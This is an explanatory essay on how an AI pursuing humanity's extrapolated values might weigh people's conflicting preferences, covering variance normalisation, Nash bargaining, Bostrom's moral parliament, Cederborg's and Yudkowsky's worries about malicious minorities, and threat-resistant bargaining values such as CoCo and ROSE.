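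But two people with the same evidence can still draw different conclusions if they started from different assumptions, such as how much to trust simple explanations. Critch assumes the parties already know each other's opinions and still disagree. People who have to approve the procedure before any extrapolation also have only their present beliefs to go on. The terrorists and the atheist in Yudkowsky's story both accept a long extrapolation because each side expects it to prove them right, so their agreement is a bet of the same kind.

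### Giving every party the same variance

The simplest way to set fixed weights without bargaining is to give every party's worst option 0 and its best option 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reject this method because it depends only on the extremes. In their example, Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad under the second as those ten billion lives are under the first, so Sophie must tell the truth to a murderer who has come for her family.

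MacAskill and colleagues propose equalising the variance instead. A utility function's variance is the average squared distance of its values from their mean, so it depends on how much a party values each of the options. The aim is to give every theory, or every person, an "equal say". Some people object that it is strange to speak of fairness to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues discuss this objection, which does not apply when the parties are people.

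Their first argument starts from a party that is indifferent between all the options and so has no influence on the total. The further a party's utility function is from indifference, the more influence it has. If we treat the function's values as coordinates and measure distance in the ordinary way, its distance from the nearest indifferent function is proportional to its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Functions with equal variance are therefore equally far from indifference and have equal influence. Other distance measures lead to equalizing the ranges, or the average distances from the median option, and MacAskill and colleagues admit that the ordinary measure isn't obviously the right one.

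Their second argument borrows the idea of voting power. Suppose nobody yet knows how support will divide between the possible views, and one view gains a tiny amount of extra support. The views have equal say if this improves the expected outcome by the same amount whichever view gains, as judged by that view on its normalised scale. They prove that only variance normalisation satisfies this condition. If they count only how often the extra support changes the decision, not how much the change matters, they get a different method, which equalises the average difference between two random options.

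The table applies several rules to A and B and their stock of resources. For the variances, it treats every split as equally likely.

| Rule | Weight on B's utility if A's weight is 1 | A's share | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 1 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Nash, both baselines zero | 1.15 | 67% | 0.58 |
| Equal variances | 1.22 | 62.5% | 0.61 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, both baselines zero | 1.24 | 62% | 0.62 |
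| Nash, B's baseline 0.5 | 1.54 | 41% | 0.77 |

With both baselines at zero, equal variances give nearly the same result as bargaining. But the variance depends on how one counts the options. If the splits are evenly spaced in B's utility instead of in resources, A's share under equal variances rises from 62.5 to 73 per cent. MacAskill and colleagues suggest weighting each option by the probability the decision-maker would have given it before having any evidence. When the parties are different people, they would have to agree on one set of starting probabilities or have someone choose it for them.

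### The man who wants exactly one thing

Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes Bob, who gives one option the highest possible utility and every other option the lowest. An AI that added up everyone's utilities after scaling them to equal variance would give Bob complete control, even if billions of ordinary people considered his favourite option the worst.

Suppose there are 10,000 options, and Bob values one of them at 1 and the rest at 0. The standard deviation of his utilities is the square root of 0.0001 × 0.9999, or about 0.01. To bring it up to 1, the AI multiplies his utilities by 100, so the gap between his favorite option and the others becomes about 100. For someone who values half the options at 1 and the other half at 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the rescaled gap is only 2, so Bob counts as much as about 50 such opponents.

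Bob's stake grows with the square root of the number of options. To outweigh eight billion opponents with a stake of 2 each, he needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. Sixty-eight independent yes-or-no choices produce more than that, and an AI deciding how to arrange the world would face far more choices. Cederborg argues that ordinary people can't match Bob, because anyone who likes a pleasant world will like a huge number of slight variations on it nearly as much.

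The two related methods favour Bob even more. With 10,000 options, he outweighs about 2,500 of these opponents if the AI equalises the average difference between options, and about 5,000 if it equalises the average distance from the median. If the AI equalises ranges instead, Bob has the same stake as anyone else, so two opponents are enough to defeat him. But a small group of people who care only about lying could then decide whether everyone else may lie.

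A defender of equal variances could say that Bob's influence over one option is balanced by his having no say among the other 9,999, since he doesn't care which of them happens. This is a fair answer when there are many separate decisions and Bob cares about only one of them. It fails when the AI makes a single choice that settles everything, because Bob's opponents then get nothing in return for losing. The voting-power argument doesn't justify equal variances here either, since it concerns a tiny addition to a view's support, and with enough options Bob's stake is no longer small compared with everyone else's.

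Counting options more coarsely would reduce Bob's power. If the 10,000 options were sorted into 100 groups and Bob wanted only one group, his stake would be about 10. Whoever drew up the groups would then decide how much he counts. If the AI relied on what people said they wanted, they might also claim to have preferences like Bob's. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that, except for dictatorship, every normalisation that yields Pareto-optimal outcomes is vulnerable to lying.

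Bob would fare very differently under Nash's rule. If he faces 50 opponents who all like some other option, and everyone's baseline is 0, the rule gives his option a 1 in 51 chance, whatever the total number of options. Cederborg thinks that bargaining from a random-dictator baseline also has a serious flaw, but Bob can't exploit it just by wanting only one thing.

### Ending up worse off than without a deal

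Treutlein objects that an ordinary party can lose out under normalisation. In his example, two players each choose between two actions. If each does what is best by its own values, both get 0. The first player's other action would lower its own utility by 1 and raise the second player's by 3. The second player's other action would leave both worse off, so it has nothing to offer in return.

The two utility functions already have equal variances across the four possible outcomes, so rescaling them changes nothing important. The total is largest when the first player makes the sacrifice, which leaves it with −1 and the second player with 3, so the first player would do better to refuse. The same problem arises with the stock of resources. If B could get a utility of 0.75 without an agreement, it would still get only 0.61 when the variances are equalized.

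This objection is strong when the players are distant civilisations, which can decline to cooperate, but weaker against an AI that acts for everyone whether or not they agree. A utilitarian might reply that morality often requires people to give up 1 so that somebody else can have 3. But that assumes the 1 and the 3 measure the same thing, and here only the choice of normalisation makes them comparable. The first player could reasonably object to a loss justified only by a statistical convention.

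### A scale made from rankings

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, put two parties' preferences on a common scale in another way. Their example is the dispute in 59 BC between the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus. They measure a policy's value to a consul by the share of all possible policies that he considers no better than it. A policy worth 0.8 to Caesar is therefore at least as good for him as 80 per cent of the possible policies. They then choose the policy that maximises the smaller of the two values rather than their sum.

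This method gives A and B half the stock each. The scale depends only on B's preference for more over less, not on its attitude to gambles, so B doesn't get a smaller share for being easy to satisfy, as it does under Nash's rule. Someone who believes that one party cares much more than the other about the difference between two policies will find the scale too crude.

This scale would give Bob, who wants only one thing, almost no influence. The model excludes parties that are indifferent between so many options, but if we applied the same count to Bob, his favourite option would be worth 1 and each of the others 0.9999, because he considers 9,999 of the 10,000 options no better than that one. He would gain only 0.0001 from getting his way. This is safer for everyone else, but even if Bob had a good reason to dread the other options, he would still score as almost perfectly content with any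 of them.

Echenique and Núñez also describe a procedure that leads two parties to this compromise without an arbitrator who knows what they want. Caesar offers a set of policies. Bibulus either picks a policy from that set or rejects it and offers his own set, which must be at least as large. If he rejects Caesar's set, Caesar must choose a policy from Bibulus's.

Suppose A goes first in dividing the stock and offers only the splits that give it at least 60 per cent. This set contains 40 per cent of all possible splits. B can reject it and offer a set of the same size, the splits that give A at most 40 per cent, and A then gets at most 40 per cent. If A instead offers every split that gives it at least half, B gains nothing by rejecting the set and picks the even split. Offering a smaller set first would hurt A, because B could then reply with an equally small one.

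The method depends on how one measures the set of policies, as variance normalisation does. Echenique and Núñez prove that for any Pareto-optimal outcome in which neither party gets its favourite, some measure makes that outcome the compromise. Someone who wanted one of these outcomes could therefore get it by choosing the measure, much as a follower of Harsanyi could by choosing the weights. Echenique and Núñez present their scale as a practical proposal and say they haven't solved the ethical problem of comparing people's gains.

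### What people call the best compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the largest sum or the largest product. They asked US adults to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. Each proposal improved something for every group, such as waiting times, travel times, the cost of a visit or years of life. Participants had to pick the "best compromise".

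In one scenario, one proposal saves one group $1 per medical visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 compared with 153), but the second has the larger product (about 133,000 compared with about 10,000). A third proposal is worse by both measures.

The researchers ran four versions of the test with 102 people in each. One used only text, and the other three added charts of the sum, the product or both. Each version produced 216 answers to scenarios where the two rules disagreed. Without charts, 116 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum, while random guessing would have produced about 72 of each. With charts, even when they showed only the sum, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum.

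Participants found the task hard without charts. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers matched it, against 85 to 100 in the versions with charts. Moore and colleagues also tested the language models of the time, though those results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 favoured the product more strongly than people did, but when the two rules agreed, its answers often matched the proposal they favoured no better than chance.

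Participants clearly preferred the product, but this doesn't show that they reject adding, since the product rule amounts to adding up logarithms. A participant who thinks that the first $50 helps a group more than the next $50 may choose $51 for everyone because it gives the largest total benefit. The experiment can't distinguish that person from someone who wants an outcome all the groups could accept. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for such an outcome.

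The choice of rule may also make no difference in most cases. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing collections of moral judgements, the rules gave different results in 0.7 to 15 per cent of cases. Their experiment also left out the hardest conflicts between moral systems, because every group gained something from every proposal and no group wanted another to suffer.

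## A moral parliament with a one per cent minority that wants to do harm

In one version of CEV, delegates for everyone's extrapolated values negotiate and vote in an imaginary parliament. This lets minorities protect what they care about most, but a minority could also gain a lot of influence because it wants everyone else to suffer.

### How the parliament works

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, originally proposed the parliament as advice for one person torn between moral theories. She imagines that each theory sends delegates to a parliament, in proportion to how likely she thinks the theory is to be true. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and she does what they decide. Bostrom developed the idea with the philosopher Toby Ord and called it a kind of metaphor, roughly right but under-determined.

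If a simple majority decided everything, delegates for a theory with 51 per cent of the seats would never need to bargain. To avoid this, Bostrom has the delegates believe that an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of being carried out, although the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. In his example, a person has 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism. She lives selfishly, except that she donates part of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates give up their influence on other issues to get this one.

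Bostrom's trick implies a random-dictator baseline, though he doesn't mention a baseline. If the delegates can't agree, each votes for its own favourite and expects a lottery in which a party's chance of getting everything equals its share of the seats. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, also base their preferred version on proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

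### Why CEV borrowed it

Arbital's argument that a few vegans could protect animals under CEV depends on this parliament, which is also part of its answer to why CEV extrapolates only humans, not other mammals. In Arbital's view, if most people don't care about animals, it is fair that those who do must use up some of their own "negotiating strength" to protect them, because the programmers have no particular reason to listen to people who care about animals rather than anyone else.

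Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of people are vegans. Everyone else values their favourite future, which includes some animal suffering, at 1, and the same future without the suffering at 0.995. A vegan dictator would devote all resources to animals, which the others value at 0. With a random-dictator baseline, the others expect 0.99, so they gain by agreeing to the 0.995 future in return for the vegans' votes. The vegans gain too, because they swap a 1 per cent chance of getting everything for the certainty of what matters most to them. If the other 99 per cent could outvote them, the vegans would have nothing to offer.

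The vegans offer to give up their chance of winning the lottery. How much this is worth to the others depends on how bad a vegan victory would be for them. Here they would lose 1 if the vegans won, so a 1 per cent chance of that is an expected loss of only 0.01. A minority whose victory would be a catastrophe for everyone else can offer them far more by giving up the same chance.

### Fanatics and heretics

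Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a tiny number of fanatics who consider everyone else a heretic and want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. They sincerely believe that heretics deserve it, so they aren't bluffing to get better terms. Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so errors in the extrapolation don't affect the outcome. The delegates take a single vote on what kind of AI should come next. He avoids a series of separate votes because Newberry and Ord show that these can lead the parliament to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

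The fanatics most want what Cederborg calls the maximum punishment, in which the AI uses all its ingenuity against each heretic. They would give up a small chance of that for a large chance of a lesser punishment. Their delegates will vote for the maximum unless most of the heretics' delegates agree to vote for the lesser one. The heretics' delegates believe that even a few votes for the maximum might bring it about. They would rather face the lesser punishment for certain than run that risk, so they agree, and the lesser punishment wins.

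The outcome the parliament agrees on can still be appalling. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that that heretic cares about them as much as possible. It then subjects them all to the worst treatment the heretic can comprehend, for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The argument requires only that the AI can think of something far worse than this.

The same thing happens with less extreme figures. Suppose a good future is worth 1 to the heretics, the lesser punishment −100 and the maximum punishment −10 million, and 1 per cent of people are fanatics. The lottery's expected value to the heretics is about −100,000, so a certain −100 is far better for them. If the fanatics value the lesser punishment half as much as the maximum, and nothing harmless appeals to them, Nash's rule selects the lesser punishment for everyone, even if we weight the two sides by headcount.

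The fanatics don't have to threaten all the heretics equally. In another version, Cederborg divides the heretics into mild ones, who would convert as part of a deal, and severe ones, who wouldn't. The mild heretics escape punishment by converting and voting for a plan that hurts the severe ones. This is the best outcome their delegates can get for them under the parliament's rules.

The lottery never takes place. The heretics hold 99 per cent of the votes, and if they knew how the parliament counts them, they could vote for a good future and get it. Cederborg says that his thought experiment fails without the delegates' false belief in the lottery. He objects to removing that belief because any solid majority, however narrow, could then do anything it liked to everyone else.

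*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* applies this objection to rules that satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which requires choosing any option that would beat every other in a one-to-one vote. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. An AI that followed such a rule would hurt them, however much they minded. With a random-dictator baseline, the 49 per cent would at least have nearly half the chances in the lottery, which they could use to bargain.

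### What the minority can take

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He uses the word "spoilants" for people who genuinely prefer to invert other people's utility functions, or whose wishes happen to have that effect. Spoilants are especially dangerous if the same resources can do a person 100 units of harm but at most 1 unit of good, which he calls "negative skew". If 1 per cent of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, he says they can "steal the entire future". He considers this more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, perhaps including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He doesn't propose another baseline in the note.

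Yudkowsky doesn't calculate what a bargaining rule would choose, but his figures make it possible to do so. Let the majority value a good future at +1, nothing at 0 and hell at −100. Its baseline is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An outcome worth nothing to the majority is slightly better than that. The majority would therefore accept an agreement that gave the minority every resource in the universe, provided the minority did no harm with them. If hell were only 98 times as bad as a good future is good, the majority's baseline would be +0.01 and it would refuse.

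However, the baseline only determines which agreements each side would accept. Suppose the minority also values harmless uses of resources, in direct proportion to the amount, and values having all the resources as much as it values hell. If we call that value 1, the minority's baseline is 0.01. Both sides would then accept any harmless division that gives the minority between 1 and 100 per cent of the resources. Yudkowsky's note describes the end of this range that is best for the minority, which the minority would get if it could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

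Nash's rule selects a different point. If the majority gets a share x of the resources, its gain over the baseline is x + 0.01 and the minority's is 0.99 − x, so the gains always add up to 1. If we weight the sides by headcount, the majority gets 99 per cent of the total gain, which means 98 per cent of the resources. If we treat the two moral systems as equal parties, each gets half the gain, and the majority ends up with 49 per cent of the resources. The minority doesn't get everything in either case, but it gets 2 per cent in the first, twice its proportional share, and 51 per cent in the second.

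It can if hell is worse for the majority. The minority stays at 1 per cent throughout the table, and only the badness of hell changes.

| Value of hell to the majority | Majority's baseline | Minority's share, weighted by headcount | Minority's share, equal parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 1% | 1.5% |
| −10 | 0.89 | 1.1% | 6% |
| −100 | −0.01 | 2% | 51% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 11% | 100% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 100% | 100% |

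Under Nash's rule, if the parties have equal weight, the minority takes everything once hell is about 200 times as bad as a good future is good. If they are weighted by headcount, the threshold is about 10,000 times. Yudkowsky's conclusion is right for hells that bad. At his own figure of 100, it holds only if the minority gets the whole benefit of the deal.

The minority's size and how much it cares about its aims are the same in every row. Its share grows only because its victory would be worse for other people. Cederborg makes the same point with a man called Steve, who wants everyone else punished but will settle for a harmless bonus, such as extra influence over distant galaxies. Steve gets a larger bonus if he is more hateful.

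This undermines the argument about animals. Cederborg describes two activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say they oppose all suffering. Todd means it, but Jeff mainly wants other people to have the correct morality, and when he learns that most of them would still eat meat after full information and reflection, he wants them punished. They are hard to tell apart in a political argument. In the parliament, one Jeff would have far more power than a large number of Todds, even though Arbital introduced the parliament for people like Todd.

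### A minority that values only harm

These calculations assume that the minority will accept resources in place of hell. A minority that values only harm won't. Suppose it values hell in proportion to the resources devoted to it. Its baseline is a 1 per cent chance of getting all the resources, so it won't accept less than 1 per cent of them for certain. The majority loses 1 from that much hell and gains 0.99 from the rest. This leaves it at −0.01, which is slightly worse than an empty universe but exactly its baseline, so it won't accept any more hell. Nash's rule therefore can't improve on the baseline for either side, and 1 per cent of the universe becomes hell.

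Bostrom's original way of counting votes gives a different and odd result, because the majority does worse when the minority is more accommodating. Since no deal is possible, all the delegates vote for their own favourites, and the good future wins with 99 per cent of the votes, so there is no hell and the majority gets everything. But if the minority is willing to accept harmless resources, the delegates make a deal and the majority gets less, because its delegates give up resources to avoid a lottery that would never have been held.

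### How bad and how common

One commenter on Cederborg's post calls the argument a Pascal's mugging, a case in which a small chance of something enormously bad determines a decision. The commenter thinks bounded utility functions would prevent this. A bounded function has a lowest value, and if the lesser punishment is already close to that value, the maximum punishment can't be much worse.

Cederborg agrees that a function like that would change the outcome but doubts that it would describe people well. In his example, the lesser punishment is limited to what a heretic can comprehend, while a clever AI designing the maximum punishment has no such limit. He also says, rightly, that a probability of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is too high to count as a Pascal's mugging. The commenter may still be right that people's concern stops growing at some point, since an outcome can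 become more horrible without the person's utility falling in proportion. But a bound helps only if it is quite tight. In Yudkowsky's example, utility has a floor of −100, and the majority would still accept an empty universe.

Another commenter on the same post expects true fanatics to be rare, arguing that people who advocate eternal torture are confused and that probably nobody would still want it after full reflection. The commenter also suggests that future minds designed for happiness, unlike minds that evolved, might be capable of as much happiness as suffering. Both points would reduce the problem considerably. With one fanatic in a million people, hell has to be about a million times as bad as a good future is good before the majority will accept getting nothing. If hell is only as bad as heaven is good, a 1 per cent minority gets little more than its proportional share (first row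 of the table).

Cederborg replies that the parliament gives the largest bonus to whoever is most determined to hurt others, whatever group it represents and whether or not anyone in that group is religious. This is true, although the bonus could be very small in a group without much hatred.

The problem also arises with harms much milder than eternal torture. A reader who reviewed the post suggests a version with five people, cake and spanking, in which one person is a sadist. Suppose a share of the cake is worth 1 to each of the others and a spanking is worth −10. If the sadist has a one in five chance of deciding, each of the others expects 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 from the draw, so they would let him have the whole cake to avoid it. In a group of five, this happens whenever a spanking is more than four times as bad as a share of the cake is good.

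### Other baselines

If the random-dictator baseline is the problem, a designer could choose another. One possibility is no future at all, worth 0 to everybody. Another is the world's present course. A third is the worst outcome for each party, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider for moral theories. The table shows the majority's utility under Nash's rule for each baseline, with hell set at −100 and the present course set at 0.2 for the majority and 0 for the minority.

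| Baseline | Minority accepts harmless resources, by headcount | Minority accepts harmless resources, equal parties | Minority values only harm, by headcount | Minority values only harm, equal parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 0.98 | 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| No future | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| More of the same | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Worst outcome for each | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | −49.5 |

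When the minority accepts harmless resources, changing the baseline from a random dictator to no future raises the majority's result by only 0.01. When the parties count equally, most of the majority's loss comes from giving 1 per cent of people the same weight as the other 99 per cent, which is unrelated to hell. The change of baseline matters much more when the minority values only harm, because it keeps the majority's result well above 0.

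When the baseline is no future, Nash's rule still devotes about 0.01 per cent of resources to hell if we weight the parties by headcount, and 0.5 per cent if they count equally. The rule maximises the product of the parties' gains, which is zero if either party gains nothing, so it always gives something to a party that can gain, even if that party only wants to do harm.

The worst-outcome baseline is disastrous here because the majority's worst outcome is −100, so almost anything counts as a gain for it and it loses nearly all its bargaining power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to count only Pareto-optimal outcomes. This works if the minority likes harmless resources just as much as hell, since hell is then not Pareto-optimal and the result is the same as with the no-future baseline. If the minority values only harm, hell is Pareto-optimal and the remedy has no effect.

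Giving each party its own share of the resources, as in Kaczmarek and colleagues' marketplace, doesn't solve the problem either. A minority that spends its 1 per cent on hell leaves the majority at −0.01, as the lottery does.

The other two baselines favour different people. If the baseline is no future, an anti-natalist may consider it the best outcome available, so no agreement can improve on it for him and he can refuse every plan. People who like the present world have the same power when the baseline is more of the same. Someone might also prefer the present world, with its unpunished sinners, to one run by an AI that chose to leave them unpunished. If two such people regard each other as sinners, and neither will give way in return for anything else, there may be no plan both would accept.

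One team that built a working moral parliament with Nash's rule found that the results depended heavily on the default. Parties that were happy with the default had disproportionate power, and plausible defaults left few real bargains to make. The team's first default gave each party its own slice of a budget to spend. Most parties already had an option that suited them well, so any change made some of them worse off. When the team used a neutral zero as the default instead, the parties reached compromises, but many would have preferred to keep their slices.

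A more realistic baseline would be what would happen if negotiations failed. A commenter on Cederborg's post points out that a strong party may prefer to kill the people who disagree with it and then negotiate with the rest. Under a baseline that reflects actual power, a 1 per cent minority of fanatics would usually get very little. So would vegans, infants and isolated tribes, whom CEV is supposed to include even though they can't force others to take them into account.

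### Leaving out wishes to harm

Cederborg prefers to change which wishes the parliament counts. Under his proposed rule, the AI counts a preference about Steve only if it amounts to concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The same rule protects everyone else. In Yudkowsky's example, a fanatic who won the lottery could then use the resources only in harmless ways. The majority's baseline rises from −0.01 to 0.99, and the minority gets 1 per cent of the resources whether or not we weight by headcount.

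The rule requires someone to decide which preferences are about Steve. A wish to dam a river is about water and electricity, but the dam may flood Steve's house. A wish to imprison murderers is about the murderers, who wouldn't approve of counting it, so the AI might have to ignore it. Cederborg admits that it will often be unclear whether a design gives people this influence, which he considers necessary for safety but far from sufficient. The precautions in Yudkowsky's proposal work later, by checking the final result.

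Cederborg draws the much broader conclusion that any AI that does what a group wants gives Steve no meaningful influence over which preferences about him it adopts. That conclusion is too strong for some kinds of bargain. If the baseline is no future and Steve is a party in his own right, Nash's rule excludes any outcome he considers worse than that baseline, however many people hate him. But an anti-natalist has the same protection and can use it to prevent any future at all.

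## Threats made to improve a bargain

A party may commit to doing harm unless the others give it better terms, even if, unlike Cederborg's fanatics, it doesn't want to hurt anyone. Economists worked out how such threats affect a bargain long before anyone proposed extrapolating values.

### Nash's second model

Nash's 1950 model takes the baseline as given, but *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) lets the parties choose it. Each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail. The two commitments determine the baseline, and the parties then apply Nash's original rule. Since each side can foresee that second step, it commits to whatever will get it the best final terms, even if it would hate to follow through.

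Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten on the difference between variable-threat and fixed-threat models. Threats are variable if each party can choose among several ways to retaliate and commit to one, and fixed if the situation determines what everyone gets without an agreement.

Suppose A and B can divide 10 units of something that both value equally and can transfer to each other, which economists call transferable utility. If both get nothing without an agreement, Nash's rule gives each 5. Now suppose A can commit to an act that it would carry out if talks failed, leaving A with −1 and B with −9. The baseline total is then −10, so agreeing to divide the 10 units improves the total by 20. Nash's rule splits that improvement equally, so A gets −1 + 10 = 9 and B gets −9 + 10 = 1. B gets 4 units fewer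 than without the threat, even though A never carries it out.

A's share is always 5 plus half the difference between the two baseline payoffs (A's minus B's). A threat therefore helps A only if it would hurt B more than it would hurt A. An act that reduced each side's payoff by 9 would leave the split at 5 each.

If B can make the same threat, each side does better by threatening whatever the other does. Threatening raises a party's share from 5 to 9 if the other makes no threat, and from 1 to 5 if it does. When both threaten, the baseline is (−10, −10) and they are back to 5 each. This does no damage as long as talks always succeed. But suppose they fail one time in ten and the parties then do what they committed to. The average payoffs, with A's first, are:

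| | B makes no threat | B threatens |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 4.5, 4.5 | 0, 8 |
| A threatens | 8, 0 | 3.5, 3.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with threatening as defection.

The weak point in Nash's model is the assumption that A is committed to its threat. Once talks have failed, A would save a unit by doing nothing, so B has reason to doubt the threat unless something forces A to carry it out. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that this is much less of a problem when two parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. It remains a problem for parties that will bargain only once.

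### Two hot-dog sellers

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) applies the theory to two hot-dog sellers. Every day, each seller chooses between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first seller makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they go to the same place. The table shows their daily profits in dollars, with the first seller's profit listed first.

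| | Second at airport | Second at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First at airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| First at beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

If the sellers act separately, both go to the beach and make $400 between them. They could make $680 if the second went to the airport, but he would want compensation. Kalai and Kalai set the amount using the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. Each seller starts with half of the largest total, $340. The calculation then adds a hypothetical contest in which each tries to beat the other by as much as possible, and the loser pays the winner half the margin. In this contest both go to the beach and the first wins by $200, so he ends up with $440 and the second with $240. To reach this split, the second goes to the airport and the first pays him $160.

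When side payments are possible, the CoCo value gives the same result as Nash's 1953 model. That result seems reasonable here because each seller would go to the beach whether or not he wanted to hurt the other. But the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, points out that the CoCo value also rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. If one party acquires an option that it doesn't care about but the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first can demand $500. Suppose the second seller buys a stink bomb that would cost the first $200 wherever he went. The first seller's winning margin then falls to zero, and each gets $340.

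Diffractor blames one of the conditions Kalai and Kalai use to derive the value, that a party never loses by gaining a new option. Kalai and Kalai defend this condition by arguing that an arbitrator should not punish people for revealing what they can do, since one of those options may produce the largest total. Diffractor's counterexample is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car was built without a steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. If that car gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that its driver swerve some of the time. Similarly, someone might pay a party that could not help doing harm, but would have no reason to pay one that could stop.

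### Making threats less profitable

Diffractor's first remedy restricts what each party may plan to do if talks fail. Each plan must be the party's best response to the other's plan, by its own values. The parties may also follow a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, if neither would gain by ignoring it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The parties then choose the outcome with the largest total and split the improvement over the equilibrium equally. This rules out A's threat because A would rather have 0 than −1, so A and B go back to 5 each.

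Some threats still pass the test. A's threat passes if doing the harm would be as good for A as doing nothing. A punishment can also pass if the party threatening it never expects to carry it out. Suppose the second seller plans to go to the beach and set off his stink bomb only if the first comes too. If the first plans to stay at the airport to avoid it, the second loses nothing by his plan, so it counts as a best response. Diffractor also admits that a game may have many such equilibria, with no obvious way to choose among them, and that it is unclear how to apply the method to more than two parties.

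Diffractor later developed a different solution, the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". For two parties that can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. A lottery decides who moves first.
2. The first mover commits to an action. It assumes that the other would otherwise do whatever suits it best, and pays it just enough to do what gives the largest total after that action.
3. The second mover proposes the best plan overall. It guarantees the first mover what step 2 would have given it and keeps the rest.
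4. Each party's value is its average over the two possible orders.

If the first hot-dog seller moves first, he goes to the beach. The second would otherwise join him and make $100, so the first pays him $20 on top of the $80 he makes at the airport, and keeps $580. If the second seller moves first, he goes to the beach. The first would otherwise join him and make $300, so the second could pay him $60 on top of the $240 he makes at the airport, and keep $140. They can do better by swapping places, so the first goes to the beach, brings the second's income up to $140 and keeps $540. Averaged over the two orders, the first gets $560 and the second $120.

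The table compares the two values when the second seller can do various kinds of damage at no cost to himself.

| What the second seller can do | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Sell hot dogs only | 440, 240 | 560, 120 |
| Cost the first $200 wherever he goes | 340, 340 | 560, 120 |
| Cost the first $1,000 wherever he goes | −60, 740 | 560, 120 |
| Cost the first $1,000, but only if he joins the second at the beach | 360, 320 | 530, 150 |

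A stink bomb that works everywhere doesn't change the ROSE value. The first seller loses as much from it when he cooperates as when he does what he likes, so his cooperation is no cheaper to buy. The threat in the last row does make it cheaper, because the second seller no longer has to pay $60 to keep the first away from the beach. The second seller gains $30 on average from this threat, and a more damaging bomb would not increase his gain. ROSE therefore limits the profit from conditional threats without removing it.

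ROSE also limits what a party can gain from sincere malice. If the second seller enjoyed doing $1,000 of damage as much as receiving $10, his ROSE value would rise by $10. With a random-dictator baseline, a malicious party's gain increases with the amount its victims would suffer. But the sellers can use money to put their gains on a common scale, and moral systems can't. Diffractor extends ROSE to parties without money by weighting their utilities, but has not proved that a solution always exists, and some bargaining problems have several solutions.

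ROSE also depends on Diffractor's stipulation that whoever moves second does what suits it best. Without this, the second mover could announce that it would punish any first move it disliked, the first mover could threaten to punish that announcement, and so on.

The assumption can also remove bargaining power that most people consider legitimate. Suppose a baker can either hand over a loaf or throw it away, and a customer who values the loaf at $4 can only decide what to pay. The CoCo value gives each of them $2. ROSE gives the baker nothing, because throwing away the loaf would hurt the customer without benefiting him, though most people would say he was only declining to help her.

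### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier, the philosopher who argued for constrained maximisation, draws the distinction that ROSE doesn't. In *Morals by Agreement*, he excludes from the baseline anything a party gained by making others worse off than they would have been in that party's absence. He calls this a proviso, after John Locke's condition that people who take property from the commons must leave enough for others. A's threat would leave B with −9, whereas B would have 0 if A didn't exist, so the proviso excludes the threat. A customer without a loaf is no worse off than if there were no baker, so the baker can still bargain for his $2.

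Gauthier defends the proviso with a story about masters who offer to free their slaves if they agree to keep serving voluntarily. Both sides seem to gain, since the slaves escape the whip and the masters no longer have to use it. Once free, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving. Gauthier concludes that people have no reason to keep an agreement whose terms depend on earlier coercion.

His proviso and Diffractor's best-response test disagree about some familiar cases.

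| What a party does if talks fail | Best-response test | Proviso |
|---|---|---|
| Does costly harm to get better terms | Excludes it | Excludes it |
| Does harm because it wants to | Allows it | Excludes it |
| Goes on strike and loses its wages | Excludes it | Allows it |
| Dumps waste in a river and happens to kill fish downstream | Allows it | Allows it |

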